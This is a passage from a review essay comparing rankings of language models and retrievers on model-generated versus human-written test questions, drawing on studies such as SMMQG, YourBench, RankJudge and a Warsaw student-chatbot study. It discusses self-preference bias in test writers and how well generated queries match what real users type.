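Tau averaged only 0.08 with context precision, a measure in which a model judges whether the relevant passages come near the top of the retriever's list. GPT-4o wrote its questions from individual documents, and the retriever usually ranked the best passage first, so all four settings scored high. On most of the human question sets, the one-passage setting did clearly worse, because a single passage was often not enough. A company that used this measure to tune its system on generated questions might therefore retrieve only one passage and give its users worse answers.

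In the other experiment, the retriever stayed the same and the answering model varied among GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and Claude 3 Haiku. The generated and human questions often produced different rankings, and tau was negative for some combinations of collection and measure. The disagreement also appeared on measures that don't use the reference answers, so a mismatch between the two sets of reference answers can't be the only cause.

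The researchers suspect that the generated questions, which were simpler and more specific, suited the way some models answer better than others. GPT-4o may also have benefited from having written the questions. The researchers conclude that generated tests can help choose retriever settings but are much less reliable for choosing a model.

The five models may have been too close in accuracy for tests this small to rank reliably, as in Gill and colleagues' CondaQA comparison. If two models truly answer 80% and 85% of questions correctly, a 100-question test would put the better one ahead about 82% of the time. Two such tests would agree on the order only about 71% of the time, for an average tau of about 0.4, even if both were sound. The researchers ran no significance tests because they had so few systems. They also didn't compare one set of human questions with another, so it is hard to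 tell how much of the disagreement comes from using model-written questions.

### Thirteen models on twelve datasets

In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) ranked 13 models, which makes their result less likely to be due to chance. They sampled 100 passages from each of twelve datasets that already had human-written questions, and had language models write new questions about the same passages. The 13 models then answered both sets of questions without seeing the passages, which tests what they remember, whereas SMMQG's answering models could read the sources.

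Llama 4 Maverick rewrote many of the human-written questions before the models were tested on them, because they made sense only beside the passage. For example, a question about what day "the game" was played became one that names Super Bowl 50 and its stadium. Llama 4 Maverick also wrote the wrong options for most of the multiple-choice versions. Both tests therefore contain model-written wording, which probably makes them agree more.

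Majurski and Matuszek measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares each system's position in the two rankings and penalises one large move more than several small ones. It is usually higher than tau. For the eight systems on SMMQG and MMQA, it is 0.95 and tau is 0.86.

When five models each contributed questions to a single pool, the ranking on generated multiple-choice questions had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the ranking on human ones. The scores themselves agreed less well, with a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, of 0.74 across all combinations of model and dataset. When models had to write an answer instead of picking an option, the Spearman correlation fell to 0.61. SMMQG also asks for written answers, so 0.61 is the more relevant figure for tests like it.

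The paper also contains a Spearman correlation of 0.97, but that one compares two generated tests with each other and involves no human questions.

Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. The table gives the Spearman correlation with the human ranking for some of the question-writing models.

| Question-writing model | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
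| Five models pooled | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The weakest question writer produced a nearly useless multiple-choice ranking, but the strongest models weren't the best question writers either. GPT-4.1 mini wrote multiple-choice questions so easy that every model scored close to 100%. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that its long questions contained hints to the answers.

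A second comparison in the paper is more convincing because the model that wrote the questions was not one of the 13 being ranked. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote questions from six textbooks on subjects in MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. The ranking on these questions had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, even though the exam's questions didn't come from those textbooks.

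Majurski and Matuszek also read 120 of these questions and found that nine (7.5%) had a fault in the question or answer. Raters marked a similar share of SMMQG's reference answers wrong (7.3%). A ranking can evidently hold despite that many errors when the models differ as much as these did, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4.1.

### How well two human-made tests agree

In *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) tested Majurski and Matuszek's claim on another task and also compared two human-made tests with each other. SHELF contains 62,899 documents written by 25 language models, with a subject and genre assigned for each document. The main task is to sort the documents into 21 Library of Congress subject classes. Bommarito tested 24 embedding models, which, like E5-Large, only turn text into numbers and so can't have written any of the documents.

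Bommarito ran the same models on two collections that people had written and classified. One consists of passages from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books, and the other, LCSHBench, of catalogue records from university libraries. The 24 models form 276 pairs.

| Rankings compared | Spearman (95% interval) | Tau | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF and book passages | 0.87 (0.61 to 0.98) | 0.76 | 33 |
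| SHELF and catalogue records | 0.77 (0.43 to 0.96) | 0.65 | 49 |
| Book passages and catalogue records | 0.96 (0.86 to 0.99) | 0.84 | 22 |

Even the two human-made tests reverse 8% of the pairs, so a generated test shouldn't be expected to reach a tau of 1. The rates between SHELF and the two human-made tests were higher, at 12% and 18%, but the intervals overlap. These intervals reflect how the result would vary with a different choice of models. On three other tasks that used the same subject labels, the Spearman correlations between SHELF and the human collections ranged from 0.81 to 0.95, all above a threshold that Bommarito had set before running those tasks.

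The scores themselves differed. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a simple word-based classifier scored 0.88 on SHELF, 0.51 on the book passages and 0.56 on the catalogue records. One reason is that 23% of SHELF documents contain the name of their own subject class, compared with 9% of the book passages. When Bommarito deleted such giveaway words from SHELF, the models' average score fell by about 3 points, but their order hardly changed (Spearman 0.99). This is direct evidence that a flaw can make a test easier while barely changing how it ranks systems.

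Bommarito's results also show the risk of ranking too few systems. After the first nine models had finished, the Spearman correlation between the rankings on two of SHELF's own tasks, sorting by subject and sorting by genre, was only 0.45. With all 24 models, it rose to 0.815. The first nine were all small and cheap, so they probably differed less from one another than the full set did. The SMMQG comparison had eight systems, but their abilities varied much more.

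### When the writer takes its own test

Unlike the embedding models in SHELF, an answering model may have written the test it is taking. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this by changing which model wrote the test. The benchmark tests language models as judges. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same document, with a deliberate flaw in one turn of one conversation. The judge gets credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

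GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations for the main ranking of 21 models. The team then had Claude Opus 4.7 write a smaller set.

| Model | Rank when GPT-5.5 wrote the items | Rank when Opus 4.7 wrote the items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 3 |

Kendall's tau between the models' rankings on the two tests, one written by GPT-5.5 and the other by Opus 4.7, was 0.81 for all 21 models and 0.91 for the 19 that wrote neither test. Of the 210 pairs of models, 20 changed order between the tests. These included 12 of the 39 pairs containing GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 (31%) and 8 of the other 171 (5%). When each writer is removed from the ranking on its own test, GPT-5.5 is sixth of 20 on Opus 4.7's test, and Opus 4.7 is tenth of 20 on GPT-5.5's.

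The second set had only 107 usable items, compared with 652 in the first, so luck probably moved some models, but it is unlikely to account for most of the change because the other 19 models kept nearly the same order. The ranks exaggerate GPT-5.5's fall because the models in third to seventh place in the main ranking were within 53 rating points of one another, and each rating was uncertain by about 50 points either way. Once GPT-5.5 lost its lead over that group, it could drop several places at once. But the lead was 143 points, equivalent to more than double the odds of judging an item correctly, so the loss was substantial.

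Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) found no such advantage in *Synthetic Hospital*. Their benchmark consists of invented patient records built from medical exam questions. The pipeline fixes each patient's diagnoses and nearly all the reference answers before the model Kimi 2.5 writes the record. To check for bias, the researchers had GPT-5.3 write new records for 100 patients from the same facts, then tested four models on both versions. The table gives the change in each model's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when GPT-5.3 wrote the records instead of Kimi.

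| Model | Diagnosis | Summary | Finding evidence | Imaging requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.5 (original writer) | +0.025 | −0.004 | −0.074 | −0.032 |
| GPT-5.3 (new writer) | −0.010 | −0.003 | −0.144 | −0.012 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.003 | +0.003 | −0.087 | −0.020 |
| GLM 5 | −0.021 | +0.027 | −0.058 | −0.041 |

Averaged over the four tasks, Kimi lost 0.021, about the same as Opus and GLM, and GPT-5.3 lost 0.042. If models did better on their own writing, Kimi should have lost more than the others and GPT-5.3 should have gained.

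Park and colleagues describe the ranking as essentially unchanged. On each of three tasks the Spearman correlation was 0.80, which means that two adjacent models out of the four swapped places. On the evidence-finding task it was −0.40, so the order changed a lot. The order on that task probably meant little to begin with, because the four models scored within 0.035 of one another in the main results.

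The two studies may disagree because the models that wrote the tests had different tasks. In *RankJudge*, the writer decided what the conversations covered and how each flaw would show, so a model may have recognised its own idea of an evasive or muddled answer. Kimi and GPT-5.3 only put settled facts into words. The models that wrote SHELF's documents also worked to a fixed subject. Bommarito checked whether four text-generating models classified documents from their own family more accurately than others, and the differences ranged from −5 to +3 percentage points with no consistent direction. A model's advantage on tests it wrote may therefore come mostly from deciding what to ask and what counts as right. This conclusion is tentative because Park and Bommarito's checks covered only four models each.

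SMMQG should be at high risk of favouring GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote and checked the questions and judged the answers. However, the comparison with MMQA suggests that the effect is small. GPT-4-Turbo led the runner-up, Claude 3 Opus, by 3.4 points on MMQA and by 4.5 points on the matching SMMQG questions. It judged both tests, so any favouritism in judging should have affected both leads, and writing the questions added only about a point. The effect could be larger, because GPT-4-Turbo scored 96.4 on MMQA and had little room to improve. On the full SMMQG test, which has three more question styles, its lead was 6.9 points.

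### Choosing who writes the questions

The simplest remedy is to leave the question-writing model out of the ranking, which raised tau from 0.81 to 0.91 in *RankJudge*. But the writer is usually one of the strongest models available, so it is often one of the models being ranked. A team can instead write the questions with a model it doesn't otherwise intend to use, as Majurski and Matuszek did with gpt-oss-120b. That model still has to be capable, because the questions from Llama 3.2 3B ranked the models poorly.

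Another option is to pool questions from several models, which dilutes any advantage a model has on its own questions. If a model gains 6 points on its own questions but wrote only a fifth of the test, its total score rises by 1.2 points. Pooling also guards against choosing a bad writer. In Majurski and Matuszek's multiple-choice results, the 13 individual writers averaged a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with the human ranking, compared with 0.91 for the pool. For written answers, the difference was much smaller, with an average of 0.55 for individual writers and 0.61 for the pool.

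Pooling questions from several models reduces the advantage those models have over models that wrote none, but doesn't remove it. Having every tested model write an equal share of the questions would cancel out the advantage only if each model gained equally from its own questions.

Scoring each model only on questions that other models wrote removes the advantage, but the models then take different tests, which can make the comparison misleading. In AutoSciBench, when Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are scored only on each other's tasks, Opus comes out about 5 points ahead. However, Opus had written the harder tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11 points above the ten models' average on the same tasks, and Opus scored 7 points above it.

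Tang and colleagues' rating method can correct for this, because it estimates the strength of the models and the difficulty of the items together. The chance that model j gets item q right is

s(j) / (s(j) + d(q))

where s is the model's strength and d the item's difficulty. This is the formula from item response theory with both quantities written as exponentials. The method doesn't need every model to answer every item. When Tang and colleagues kept a random tenth of their results, the ranking still had a Spearman correlation above 0.95 with the full one. Discarding each model's results on its own questions should therefore cost little accuracy, provided that enough other models answer those questions. For SMMQG, Claude 3 Opus could have written half of the 1,024 questions, and GPT-4-Turbo's rating would then have come from that half alone.

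## Whether the results hold for new documents and real users

A company that tests its systems on questions generated from its own files assumes that the pipeline writes good questions from documents its developers never tried, that the scores predict how the systems would do on other tests, and that the questions resemble what the company's users will ask. One of these assumptions can hold while another fails. For example, a pipeline could write flawless questions about a travel policy without writing any that employees would ask.

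### One biology textbook

Wu and colleagues also ran SMMQG on *Concepts of Biology*, a free college textbook, with the same prompts and settings as for Wikipedia. They drew 862 sources from the book, all text or images, and generated 324 questions. Crowdworkers rated 150 of these in the same way as before.

| Rating | Wikipedia (300 items) | Biology textbook (150 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency (1 to 5) | 4.53 | 4.47 |
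| Style faithful | 98.3% | 94.7% |
| Sources relevant | 93.0% | 86.4% |
| Answerable | 94.7% | 91.2% |
| Answer correct | 92.7% | 91.2% |

The drops in answerability and correctness could easily be chance. Source relevance fell further, with about 20 biology items listing a useless source, compared with 21 in a Wikipedia sample twice the size. A gap that large would occur by chance roughly one time in 25, as would the gap in style faithfulness.

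The paper doesn't explain these drops, but source relevance may have dropped because the collection was smaller. SMMQG retrieves twice as many candidates as it needs, however poorly they match the topic. Among some 300,000 Wikipedia sources, the second-best image for "tennis" probably still shows tennis, but in a book with 862 sources it may come from an unrelated chapter. If that is the cause, a small company archive would have the same problem.

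The crowdworkers also rated no human-written questions alongside the biology ones, so their ratings have no point of comparison. Braun's study showed that average scores can vary a lot between groups of raters, so using different raters for the biology questions could have masked a larger drop in quality or made one appear where there was none. Wu and colleagues also don't report how well models answered the biology questions, so the trial can't show whether the test ranks systems sensibly.

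Wu and colleagues conclude that SMMQG "generalises well beyond Wikipedia". Their trial suggests that the method works well on something other than Wikipedia, but not that it works on documents very unlike Wikipedia. It used a textbook, which has a lot in common with an encyclopedia, including edited prose, sections on a single subject and captioned pictures. The textbook had also been free online for about a decade, so GPT-4-Turbo may well have been trained on it. Scanned invoices, slide decks and half-finished spreadsheets are much less tidy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test noisy sources and that the method needs a model capable of understanding the documents.

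*YourBench* has broader evidence on unfamiliar documents. Human raters found about 85% of its questions valid, and those questions were written from Tempora-0325, a collection of 7,368 public documents that appeared after 1 March 2025, including government, corporate, legal, medical and news texts. The documents were almost certainly too recent for the question-writing models to have seen in training. So models can write mostly valid questions about new material in many genres. However, the paper gives only an overall rate, so good results on news, for example, could hide poor results on legal documents. The documents were also finished publications, which are easier to read than most files in a company's shared folders.

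### Seven copies of an exam

*YourBench* tested whether generated tests predict scores elsewhere by recreating parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam long used to compare language models. The pipeline used a few Wikipedia pages on each of seven subjects to write new questions in the style of the exam. Each recreated part took less than five minutes and cost less than $2. Eight open models from 2023 and 2024 then answered both the original and the new questions.

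When the team averaged each model's scores over the seven subjects, both tests ranked the models in the same order (a Spearman correlation of 1). Across all 56 combinations of model and subject, the correlation was only 0.30. The scores for individual subjects explain the difference, and the table covers four of those subjects. Its last column, calculated from the published scores, shows how well the original and the copy agree on the order of the eight models within each subject.

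| Subject | Qwen2.5 72B, original | Qwen2.5 72B, copy | Spearman correlation of the two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 93.4% | 77.5% | 0.81 |
| Social science | 91.0% | 52.1% | 0.88 |
| Virology | 56.0% | 65.1% | 0.92 |
| World religions | 90.6% | 57.6% | 0.93 |

Within a subject, the copies rank the models well. But they are much harder than the originals in some subjects and easier in others, so scores can't be reliably compared between subjects. Qwen2.5 72B looks weak in virology and strong in social science on the original exam, and the reverse on the copies. A company could therefore use such tests to choose between two models, but using them to find out whether its system handles personnel questions worse than legal ones would be risky.

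Seven of the eight models scored between 46% and 52% on the social science copy, although they ranged from 80% to 92% on the original. Such different models would be unlikely to score so similarly on a sound test of general knowledge. The copy may ask about details of the Wikipedia pages that no model remembered, or many of its reference answers may be wrong. The human raters judged the Tempora questions, not these, so their validity rate doesn't show whether either explanation is right.

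The perfect agreement on averages also involved some luck. On the copies, Llama 3 8B led Llama 2 70B by 0.4 points, and the older Qwen 72B led Qwen2.5 7B by 0.2, but each average was uncertain by about a point. A second run could easily have swapped either pair. (These gaps come from the subject scores. The averages printed in the paper don't match those scores and would reverse the two Qwen models.) The broader result is still convincing because the models differed a lot, and the large differences also showed up correctly on the generated test.

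### Agreement with a test that Claude wrote

Agreement with MMLU means less if MMLU's ranking of models is unstable. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) changed the order of MMLU's answer options or put every correct answer under the same letter, and the ranking shifted. They therefore rejected multiple-choice tests as a reference for their own benchmark.

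One benchmark measures how well a model knows a research field. Its pipeline takes sentences from research papers and cuts each one off just before a technical term, without using a language model to write the items. For example, a sentence about reinforcement learning stops at "the use of an Experience", and the missing word is "Replay". The model being tested gives every possible next word a probability, and it does well if the right word ranks near the top.

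To check the benchmark against a trustworthy reference, the researchers extracted 281 similar items by hand from a 2025 textbook on deep learning, which is part of their own field, artificial intelligence. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 write a set from 20 keywords. They tested six models on both sets and on the pipeline's set. The models' scores on the handmade set had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with their scores on the Claude-written set and 0.99 with their scores on the pipeline's set.

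The study has a handmade question set only for artificial intelligence. For physics and society, population biology, and economics, the researchers compared the pipeline's results only with items written by Claude, reasoning that Claude's items had matched the handmade ones in artificial intelligence. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and the study does not show that Claude writes equally good items about population biology. The match was uncertain even in artificial intelligence, because with six models, a correlation of 0.91 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.38 to 0.99.

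Claude also worked from keywords that the pipeline had chosen, so the two tests covered the same topics and probably agreed more as a result. The results suggest that the two tests measure something similar in all four fields, but only one field has a comparison with human work.

### Generated reports and real ones

SynthDocBench, the test built on generated reports, can be compared with MMLongBench-Doc, whose questions are about real PDFs of similar length. Verma and colleagues found published MMLongBench-Doc scores for six of the models they tested.

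| Model | SynthDocBench | MMLongBench-Doc |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 58.6% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 46.3% |
| InternVL3 78B | 38.3% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 8.1% | 25.1% |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings of six models is 0.657, and four of the 15 pairs of models change order. Two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about one time in 11. Verma and colleagues take the correlation as support for their ranking. Because it is below 1, they also conclude that SynthDocBench measures something extra. Six models are too few to support both conclusions, since ordinary noise would also pull the correlation below 1.

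Gemini leads Qwen3-VL by 14 points on generated reports but trails it by 12 on real ones. This reversal at the top of the ranking would matter most to a buyer. Verma and colleagues suspect that their charts, drawn with web software, resemble those in Gemini's training data.

Part of the disagreement between the two tests may also come from how the models received the pages, rather than from the use of generated documents. Verma and colleagues joined five pages into each image, and the published scores on real documents may come from a different set-up. Gemini scored 72.5% with five pages per image, 79.2% with ten, and 36.9% with one, which was slightly below GPT-4o's 37.4% with one page.

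### What students asked

Good questions and sensible rankings don't show that the test resembles what users ask. Wu and colleagues designed SMMQG to match the questions a system is likely to encounter, but they never compared its questions with any from users. They count the questions' fluency as an advantage because bad phrasing doesn't interfere with measuring a model's reasoning, but they concede that they didn't test how models handle badly phrased questions, which users may write.

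Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, made this comparison for a chatbot at a mathematics and computing faculty in Warsaw. They used Gemini Notebook, Google's tool for working with a set of documents, to write 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and PDFs, keeping the default settings as a busy developer might. They also asked students what they had recently needed to know about their studies and collected 322 different questions from 89 people.

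| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Questions about class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Questions that no single page or document answers | 0% | 49% |
| Pages and documents that the questions draw on | 165 | 53 |
| Share that draw on the three most used sources | 15.1% | 44.4% |

The last two rows include only the 165 student questions that a page or document could answer. A generated question might be a full sentence about the conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students wrote things like "Timetable?". A quarter of the students' answerable questions were about one source, the academic calendar, and Gemini Notebook wrote none in that category. Internships made up four times as large a share of its questions as of the students' questions, and theses made up five times as large a share.

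The difference affected the choice of retriever. Kucia and Gawlik tested semantic search in two database programs, ChromaDB and Qdrant, and a hybrid search in Qdrant that added keyword matching. The table shows how often the right source appeared in the first five results.

| Retriever | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning only, ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
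| Meaning only, Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Meaning and keywords, Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

The hybrid search is clearly best on the generated questions, so a developer who had only those would choose it. On the students' questions, the three retrievers are within three questions of each other, and the fastest is as good as any. Kucia and Gawlik call this a reversal of the ranking, but a difference of three questions out of 165 is effectively a tie. They also note that the hybrid search takes eight times as long as the fastest option. Most of the slowdown comes from the database program, since adding keywords within Qdrant multiplies the time by only 1.7. Choosing the hybrid search would still have made the chatbot slower without improving retrieval on the students' questions.

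The size of the generated set doesn't explain the difference. The hybrid search scored about the same on random samples of 165 generated questions as on the full set, and never below 82.4%. The mix of topics explains only part of it, because retrievers did worse on the students' questions in six of the seven largest categories that the two sets share. Short questions probably give a retriever too little information. In the seventh category, class schedules, a student's one-word query easily matched the main schedule page, while the more elaborate generated questions made the search less accurate.

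Even the scores on the students' questions are weak evidence of how good the retrievers are. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5%, the same as the best retriever. This baseline has an unfair advantage, because Kucia and Gawlik picked the five pages by looking at the students' questions. But the same method scored only 23.3% on the generated questions, so a generated test would not reveal that a simple list of popular links might do as well as a search engine.

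The 157 questions without a source are the most serious gap. Some needed live data or information about the student, and others were too vague to match to one document. A good chatbot would ask what the student meant, say it doesn't know, or pass the question to a person. A pipeline that writes questions from documents produces only questions that the documents answer, so its tests can't show whether a system does any of this. SMMQG has the same limitation by design.

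The gap may be smaller elsewhere. Students filling in a survey may write less than they would to a chatbot, as Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge. The 322 questions come from only 89 people, so they are not independent. A developer could also have given the question-writing model better instructions. DataMorgana, for instance, can produce short keyword queries and control the mix of users. But the developer would have to guess that more than a quarter of the questions will be about timetables, which is hard to know before anyone has used the system.

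### What encyclopedia readers typed

In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) avoided the problems of a survey by using search logs from the question-answering system of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. They compared 1,000 real queries with three sets of 1,000 that GPT-5.2 wrote from the articles. They left one set unchanged and had an older model rewrite the other two as keywords or natural questions. Real queries had a median length of 5.5 words and often just named a topic, such as "human anatomy" in Danish. The generated queries averaged 10 to 20 words.

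Hussain and Nielbo examined whether a language model should help with the search. In one common method, HyDE, a model first writes an imaginary answer, and the system searches for articles that resemble it. This finds more but is slow, taking 96 seconds per answer on average, compared with 37 for a hybrid search that uses no language model. The system declines to answer when a search finds nothing relevant, so they also measured coverage, the share of queries for which a search returned any sources.

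On real queries, the hybrid search covered 72.2% and HyDE covered 86.4%, a gain of 14.2 points. On the generated keyword queries, the gain was 32.9 points, so a team that relied on them would have expected more than twice the benefit real users would get.

Hussain and Nielbo make a stronger claim, that generated queries suggest a need for language-model help in over 90% of cases, while only 27.8% of real queries need it. The two figures don't seem to measure the same thing. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which the hybrid search found nothing. The 90% appears to come from the success rate of searches with language-model help on generated queries, which was 93% to 95%. Measured the same way as the real queries, about 39% of the generated keyword queries would need help. The generated queries still overstate the need, but by much less than the 90% figure suggests.

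Whether a query needs a language model also depends on how "need" is defined, because a search that returns something doesn't always return the best source. Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at 609 real queries for which the choice of search method greatly affected the quality of the answer. For 52.4% of them, the best method used a language model.

Keyword matching helped in only one of the two studies of real users. It raised coverage from 62.6% to 72.2% for the encyclopedia's readers but made no difference for the Warsaw students. A likely reason is that people who look something up in an encyclopedia tend to type the title of an article, while a student who types "Session end date?" wants a fact from a page with a different name. Developers therefore can't assume that short queries favour one kind of search, and need to know what their own users type.

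*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also found that real queries were shorter than generated ones, using data from a 2023 search competition. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* warns that generated tests may miss the nuance and difficulty of users' questions. It also found that such tests can help choose retriever settings, but this depends on the generated and human questions being similar in form and difficulty. In Warsaw they were very different, which may explain why the Warsaw result seems to conflict with this finding.

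### Making questions sound like people's

A pipeline can imitate real queries when it has examples of them. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAPLE, a test of search engines for machine learning papers with 2,095 generated queries. The researchers had a model condense reviewers' public comments on each paper into short points, because the comments show what experts find interesting. For each point, the question-writing model saw five human-written queries of the same kind and wrote a new one in that style. The proportions of queries about motivation, methods and results followed those in the human collection. The researchers then discarded the 36.1% of queries that stayed too close to the paper's own wording.

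Annotators saw pairs of queries without knowing their source and judged which one a person would be more likely to type into a search box for papers. Two annotators judged each pair, and a third settled disagreements.

| First kind of query | Second kind | First preferred | Tie | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPLE | Human | 12% | 78% | 10% |
| MAPLE | Model-written, with human review or editing | 30% | 58% | 12% |
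| MAPLE | Model-written | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Human | Model-written | 82% | 8% | 10% |

The annotators nearly always recognized the plain model-written queries, but they mostly couldn't tell MAPLE's queries from human ones. Imitating human examples also worked at least as well as having people correct a model's queries, and it takes much less work.

The tie with human queries is less certain than the win over the plain ones. All the published percentages are even numbers, which suggests about 50 pairs per comparison, so 12% against 10% would be six pairs against five. The two annotators also agreed only slightly more often than chance on these pairs (kappa 0.24), though low agreement is natural when the queries in a pair differ little.

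The human examples in this study were also narrow, because they came from two research collections and Wei and colleagues kept only the detailed queries. MAPLE's queries average about 24 words, more than three times as long as the Warsaw students' questions. They may be realistic for a researcher who describes a paper carefully, but most people don't search like that. The same method might produce convincing short queries if the examples were short, but Wei and colleagues didn't test this.

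Annotators who judge one pair at a time also can't see whether the whole set has the right proportions. Even if each of the 1,851 Warsaw questions had sounded exactly like a student's, the set would still have contained too many about theses and none about the academic calendar. Wei and colleagues partly addressed this by copying the mix of query types in human queries, which they could do only because they already had a collection of them.

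### Do generated questions show a system's upper limit?

Kucia and Gawlik defend generated tests despite their results. They argue that clear, detailed questions about every document measure the best a retriever can do, while real questions measure how well it handles vague and repetitive requests. On this view, a developer should run both tests and treat a large difference between the scores as a warning.

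The argument is strongest for coverage. The students' answerable questions covered only 53 sources, so they couldn't reveal a problem with the other 112. If a retriever can't find the internship rules even when the question describes them fully, the page may be missing from the index or the software may have failed to read it. A generated test can find such faults with little effort, before there are any users.

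But scores on generated questions don't set a strict upper limit on how well a system will do on real ones. The Warsaw retrievers did better on students' questions about class schedules than on generated ones. In the encyclopedia study, the hybrid search covered about 61% of the generated keyword queries and 72.2% of the real ones. A developer who took 61% as the limit would have underestimated the search and might have paid for language-model help that many users didn't need. Even where the limit holds, it doesn't show which system to choose. The hybrid search in Warsaw scored highest on generated questions but had no advantage on real ones.

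Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions from future users before choosing a retriever. That is enough to reveal large differences in length and topic, or that half the questions have no answer in the documents. It is too few to separate similar retrievers, since a score based on 100 questions is uncertain by about 10 points either way. If the retrievers score similarly, a developer can reasonably choose the faster or cheaper one and collect more questions once people start using the system.
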